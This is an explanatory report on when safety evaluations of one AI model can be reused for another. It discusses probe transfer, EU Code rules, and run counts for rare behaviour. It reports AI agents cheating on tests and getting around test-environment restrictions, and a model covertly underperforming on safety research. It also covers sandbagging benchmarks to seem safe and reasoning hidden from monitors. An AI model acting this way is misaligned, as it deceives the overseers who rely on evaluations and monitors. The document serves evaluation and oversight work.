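Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) made the harder comparison between families in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used one model with 8 to 12 billion parameters from each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and transferred directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment both ways between every pair. Their steering vectors were the difference between the average activations on examples with and without the concept. They compared these vectors at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions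 on unrelated text.

Each probe's score is how often it ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so guessing gives 50%. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin over guessing that the target model's own probe achieved. The translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 cases.

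A translated probe can keep 85% of the performance of the target model's own probe and still make many more errors. Suppose the target's own probe ranks 97% of pairs correctly, which is 47 points above the 50% expected from guessing. A translated probe that keeps 85% of those 47 points ranks about 90% correctly, so the error rate rises from 3% to 10%. That error rate could be too high for a monitor that has to find a few dangerous responses among thousands of harmless ones.

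The difference between probes and steering vectors is also less certain than it looks. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for strong and weak sharing, and nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The target probes were nearly perfect, which compresses the differences between them. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and still beat steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the ordinary text, so they may account for part of the loss in steering.

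Reading a concept and changing it seem to require different directions, even within one model. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. A probe can also read information that a model hardly uses, so transferring a probe successfully between two models doesn't show that they act on the concept in the same way.

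A third concept, whether the model could answer correctly at all, is closer to practical monitoring. Translated probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance, although the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer. The translated probes evidently responded to what the target model could answer, rather than just reproducing the first model's pattern.

Researchers have also linked the similarity of two models' representations to whether an attack on one works on the other. None of the transfer experiments described here included a state space model. These experiments require access to both models' activations, so usually only the developer could run them on closed models.

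### How often models cheat

Two models may represent truthfulness similarly and still differ in how often they act dishonestly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further results from the cheating test.

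| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name predicts a model's rate well for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places, but poorly for Google. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is closer to that of OpenAI's best model than to Gemini 4 Hydrogen's, and someone who had tested only Gemini 3.8 Flash would have overestimated Neon's rate by 55 points.

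Even two models with the same cheating rate can behave differently. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would have a cheating rate of 8%, as would a model that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. A developer could fix the first model by finding and addressing those two scenarios, but the second would need a more general fix.

The British government's AI Security Institute found less variation in a different test, which gave models hacking exercises with strict limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. With that many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. Every model the institute tested cheated, but the method differed between families.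 According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the exercise or searched the internet, while Claude models got around their test environment's restrictions.

A model can also show a propensity that its predecessor did not. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some work when it believed the work was safety research, and did not say so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, showed essentially no gap, so testing it alone would have given no reason to expect one in GPT-6 Astra.

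### How much could architecture explain?

Developers of closed models seldom publish enough about their designs for outsiders to compare architectures, but some evidence still separates the effects of architecture from those of training. The gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model's architecture doesn't change during this stage, so architecture alone cannot explain the growth. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

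Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, can also change how safe a model is without changing its design. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from thirteen families by how often they gave unsafe answers under attack. The models that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen and Llama models were consistently less safe than the originals. This comparison holds the architecture nearly constant, although it doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves unprompted.

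Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that reasoning ability and training matter more for safety than size and architecture. This conclusion is less secure because the model families differ in many ways at once. For example, the three safest models all use a mixture-of-experts architecture and reason before answering, and two of them come from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, similarly attributes cheating largely to training techniques and "not just raw capability", but it does not compare architectures.

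To measure the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train each of two designs with each of two post-training recipes. With invented cheating rates, the result might look like this:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 5% | 40% |
| Architecture B | 8% | 45% |

Here, changing the recipe shifts the cheating rate by 35 to 37 percentage points, while changing the architecture shifts it by only 3 to 5, so testing one architecture would be a fair guide to the other under the same recipe. But if architecture B cheated only 10% of the time under recipe 2, switching to that recipe would make architecture A cheat much more often and hardly affect B, so predicting the rate would require knowing both the recipe and the architecture.

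The second outcome is possible because a model can earn the same reward either honestly or by cheating. When data allow more than one solution, an architecture's inductive bias can affect which one a network learns, as it did with the flat and fading kernels of transformers and Mamba-2. Chance can also affect it, as it did in the BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues trained. Repeating a whole training run with another seed might also change the cheating rate, and none of the sources on propensities measures by how much. Each cell of the table would therefore need several runs, which is affordable for small open models but not for the largest ones.

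## Deciding whether a safety evaluation can be reused

A developer may ask you to accept a new model because an older one passed its safety tests. Safety findings carry over unevenly even within one model family, so you have to decide which of the old results still apply. The European Union has a rule for part of this decision.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The rule is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text.

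The chapter covers the most advanced models and their "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. Every provider has to assess at least four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, the provider may compare a new model with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
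- the provider has enough information about its relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, safety mitigations and affordances (such as the tools it can use);
- nobody has other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk if:

- the provider, after identifying the risks, foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
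- the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk (the provider may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk);
- the provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

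The provider also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

A new model needs low benchmark scores to count as similarly safe to a reference model, but low scores alone are not enough. Architecture matters less, since the new model can have a different design, though the provider must know the relevant details of the reference model's design. For example, a state space model could count as similarly safe to a transformer if it met the other conditions.

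In practice, a provider can use the rule mainly for its own models. Under the Code, a provider is assumed to know enough about those, but about another company's model only if it has everything needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. Developers of closed models don't share their weights with competitors, and those who publish weights often keep their training data private.

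A provider whose model qualifies doesn't have to:

- have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk;
- give outside evaluators free access after release to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions;
- update its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk identified;
- publish a summary of that report.

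The provider still has to run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The Code gives no figure for a negligible margin and doesn't expressly prohibit using a model that qualified by comparison as the next reference. If each of ten successive models scored half a point above the one before, the last would be five points above the original reference. It is safer to compare a new model with the most recent model that outsiders fully evaluated.

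The signatories and the AI Office meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes talks in July about monitoring how people use models and about developers who cite competitors' risks to justify their own, but does not mention this rule.

### When developers test a changed model again

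Under the Code, a provider must update its report if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include further post-training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. If the provider deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the similarly-safe rule as one reason to skip a six-monthly update. Another exemption is looser than the Code's, which applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. OpenAI requires only that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, so a model that had become more likely to cheat, but no more capable, could qualify. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that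 a model's risks have changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Because this trigger also depends on capability, a model with the same abilities but worse propensities might not be analysed until the next regular report. The company may assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

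The evaluation organisation METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code and does not present it as its own recommendation. This sample policy calls for light tests each time effective training compute doubles, after every phase of post-training, and before the model receives new tools. Testing after every post-training phase could catch changes in propensity that a capability trigger misses.

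Developers have also tried to set a numerical limit on how far one evaluation result applies. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its record of policy changes that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

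### Five steps

These rules tell providers when to reassess a model, but you also need a way to judge a particular result.

1. **Name the claim.** "The old model is safe" is too vague to carry over. "With these tools and instructions, the old model cheated in fewer than 0.8% of runs on these 25 kinds of task" is specific enough to check.
2. **Work out which kind of sameness the claim needs.** It may need the same outputs, the same representations or the same mechanism.
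3. **List what differs.** Include the weights, post-training, training data and architecture, as well as tools, instructions and safety filters. When the Code compares models, it compares single versions, so a result for one version doesn't automatically cover another.
4. **Choose a check that could reveal a difference.** Decide beforehand which result would make you reject the old evaluation.
5. **Decide.** Accept the result, accept a narrower claim, or require a new test. If you accept it, write down what would end your acceptance, such as another round of post-training.

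The table applies the middle steps to five kinds of claim.

| Claim about the old model | What must stay the same | A check on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot give expert help with a dangerous task | Outputs, even when testers try hard to draw out the ability | Rerun difficult benchmarks on that subject |
| It rarely cheats | Outputs in realistic situations, including unfamiliar ones | Count incidents in new runs |
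| A probe detects its false statements | The representation that the probe reads | Test the probe on labelled examples |
| Disabling certain components stops a behaviour | The mechanism | Disable them and measure the behaviour |
| A monitor catches sabotage by reading its reasoning | The link between written reasoning and actions | Plant known cases of sabotage and count how many the monitor catches |

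### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Suppose the new model completes 100 runs without cheating. If its true cheating rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. At 95% confidence, 100 clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 3%.

As a rule of thumb, n runs without cheating rule out cheating rates above 3/n. To show that a model cheats less than 0.8% of the time, you need about 3/0.008 = 375 such runs, or 373 by the exact formula.

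| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 373 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If you allow for one incident, you need about 590 runs instead of 373. A good model can also fail the test by bad luck. With a true incident rate of 0.4%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 373 runs without an incident, and with a rate of 0.1%, a 69% chance.

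Finding out whether the new model is worse than the old one takes even more runs. You would need about 2,900 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.8% to 1.6%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and that your monitor catches every incident. If it catches only half, 100 runs without an alarm rule out only rates above 6%. A low average rate can also hide a high rate in one scenario. If you spread 375 clean runs evenly over 25 scenarios, each scenario gets only 15, and the model could still cheat 18% of the time in any one of them.

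### Why a similarity score cannot replace the runs

A developer may still need hundreds of new runs even if the two models are very similar, because the similarity has to be shown. Suppose the old model cheated in 0.1% of runs, and you want to know whether the new one cheats in fewer than 0.8%. The new model's rate can exceed the old one's only if the two behave differently in some runs, so you would have to show that they differ in fewer than 0.7% of runs. That takes about 430 paired runs without a single difference, which is more than you would need if you counted the new model's incidents directly.

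Representation similarity scores are even less informative about rare behaviour, because they average over many inputs. Suppose two models have a mutual nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.700. If 0.8% of the inputs lost all their shared neighbours, the score would fall only to about 0.694, even though those inputs could be the ones that trigger the behaviour.

You could instead count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If the old model completed 1,000 clean runs and each counted for a fifth, you would need only 173 new ones. But you can't determine that fraction from a similarity score. For covert underperformance on safety research, which appeared in GPT-6 Astra but not in GPT-5.6 Sol, the right fraction would have been close to zero.

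Similarity can still help you choose what to test. You are more likely to find a problem if you concentrate new runs on the inputs where the two models differ most, although those runs won't give you the overall rate of problems.

### A fine-tuned copy

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model on customer-service conversations. The architecture and pretraining stay the same, but the post-training and final weights differ. European Commission guidelines, which METR quotes, treat the fine-tuned version as part of the same model's life cycle if the original provider makes it. That legal classification doesn't show that the fine-tuned version behaves like the original.

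A claim that the original model could not help someone make a weapon will probably still hold after fine-tuning on conversations about refunds, because they add little knowledge of chemistry. You could accept the claim after rerunning the relevant benchmarks. It is safer to reuse if the original testers used a version that did not refuse requests, since fine-tuning might weaken the refusals.

Claims about honesty, refusals or cheating need new tests, because further training alone can make a model less safe, as it did with DeepSeek's versions of Qwen and Llama. If another company did the fine-tuning, it may also lack the records needed to judge the original evaluation.

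### A successor in the same family

A new flagship model usually scores higher than the old one, so it fails the EU rule's benchmark condition. The old tests can't show that the new model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI treats the abilities it draws out in one round of testing as a minimum, even for the model it tested.

A smaller, cheaper successor might score lower than the old flagship and qualify under the rule. You could then reuse some claims about capabilities, but not claims about propensities, because these can vary widely within a model family, as Gray Swan's cheating rates for the Gemini models did.

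You can often reuse a safety test on a model's successor even when you can't reuse the old result. Related models share many mistakes, so you can start with the questions the old model failed. However, the successor could pass all of them and still have failures that the old model didn't.

### A new architecture

If the new model has a different architecture, every probe, steering vector and circuit needs to be tested again, because some may not transfer even after being translated into the new model's representations.

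You could still reuse a claim about limited capabilities if the benchmarks cover tasks on which the two architectures are likely to differ. For a transformer and Mamba, one such task is retrieving labelled items from a long text. Claims about propensities again need new runs, because researchers have not separated the effects of architecture and training well enough to predict a model's propensities.

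### Tests that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a safety evaluation can use a monitor to search that text for signs of deception or sabotage. Reusing the evaluation on a new model assumes that the model also reasons in text, that evaluators can understand the text, and that the text reflects what determines the model's actions.

Architecture can undermine the first assumption. In the earlier task of tracking five objects through a long series of swaps, a transformer probably has to write down the objects' intermediate orders, which a monitor could read. A recurrent network can keep them in its hidden state instead. A new architecture might therefore do more of its reasoning where the monitor can't read it.

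Suppose a monitor caught 90% of planted sabotage when it read the old model's reasoning, but 30% when it saw only the actions. If the new model reasons entirely in its hidden state, the 90% rate no longer applies, and evaluators would have to measure even the 30% rate again. If the monitor raised no alarms, that would be weak evidence of safety, because it would have no reasoning to read.

You can check the assumptions directly by changing a step in the written reasoning and seeing whether the model's action changes. If it doesn't, the action may not depend on that text. You can also plant known cases of sabotage and count how many the monitor catches.

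The Code partly addresses the problem. Providers must report material changes in the risk landscape, and the Code lists less legible reasoning as an example of information that may be relevant. OpenAI places the ability to evade this kind of monitoring in the middle of its three risk tiers for loss of control. A more capable successor with the same architecture could therefore also invalidate the old result.

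### The case for reuse and the case against

Repeating every evaluation can make the evaluations worse if it means rushing them. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed attempts to draw out a model's abilities. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, so reusing an evaluation could save about a month of work on a risk.

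Reusing old results also frees runs for testing the behaviours where differences between architectures matter. With 2,000 runs and ten behaviours to test separately, you could give each 200 runs, and clean results would rule out rates above 1.5%. If you could safely reuse the old results for eight behaviours, you could give the other two 1,000 runs each, and clean results would rule out rates above 0.3%.

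The main argument against reuse is that unknown differences are the most dangerous ones. The EU rule covers only differences the provider knows of or can foresee, and it exempts qualifying models from the outside testing that might uncover others. The provider also makes the initial comparison and saves money if its model qualifies. Because low scores count in a model's favour, a model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks could appear similarly safe. The Code requires providers to guard against this, but they can do so only if their tests detect it.

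The old result may also have been less certain than it looked, and a close judgement about one model gives little support to a claim about another. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

These objections are weakest for capability claims about a new model that is clearly weaker than one outsiders have tested thoroughly. Reuse often saves the most for these claims too, since some capability evaluations require experts or studies of how much a model helps people. Propensity tests are usually cheaper to repeat because many are automated, and old results are a poor guide to the new ones.
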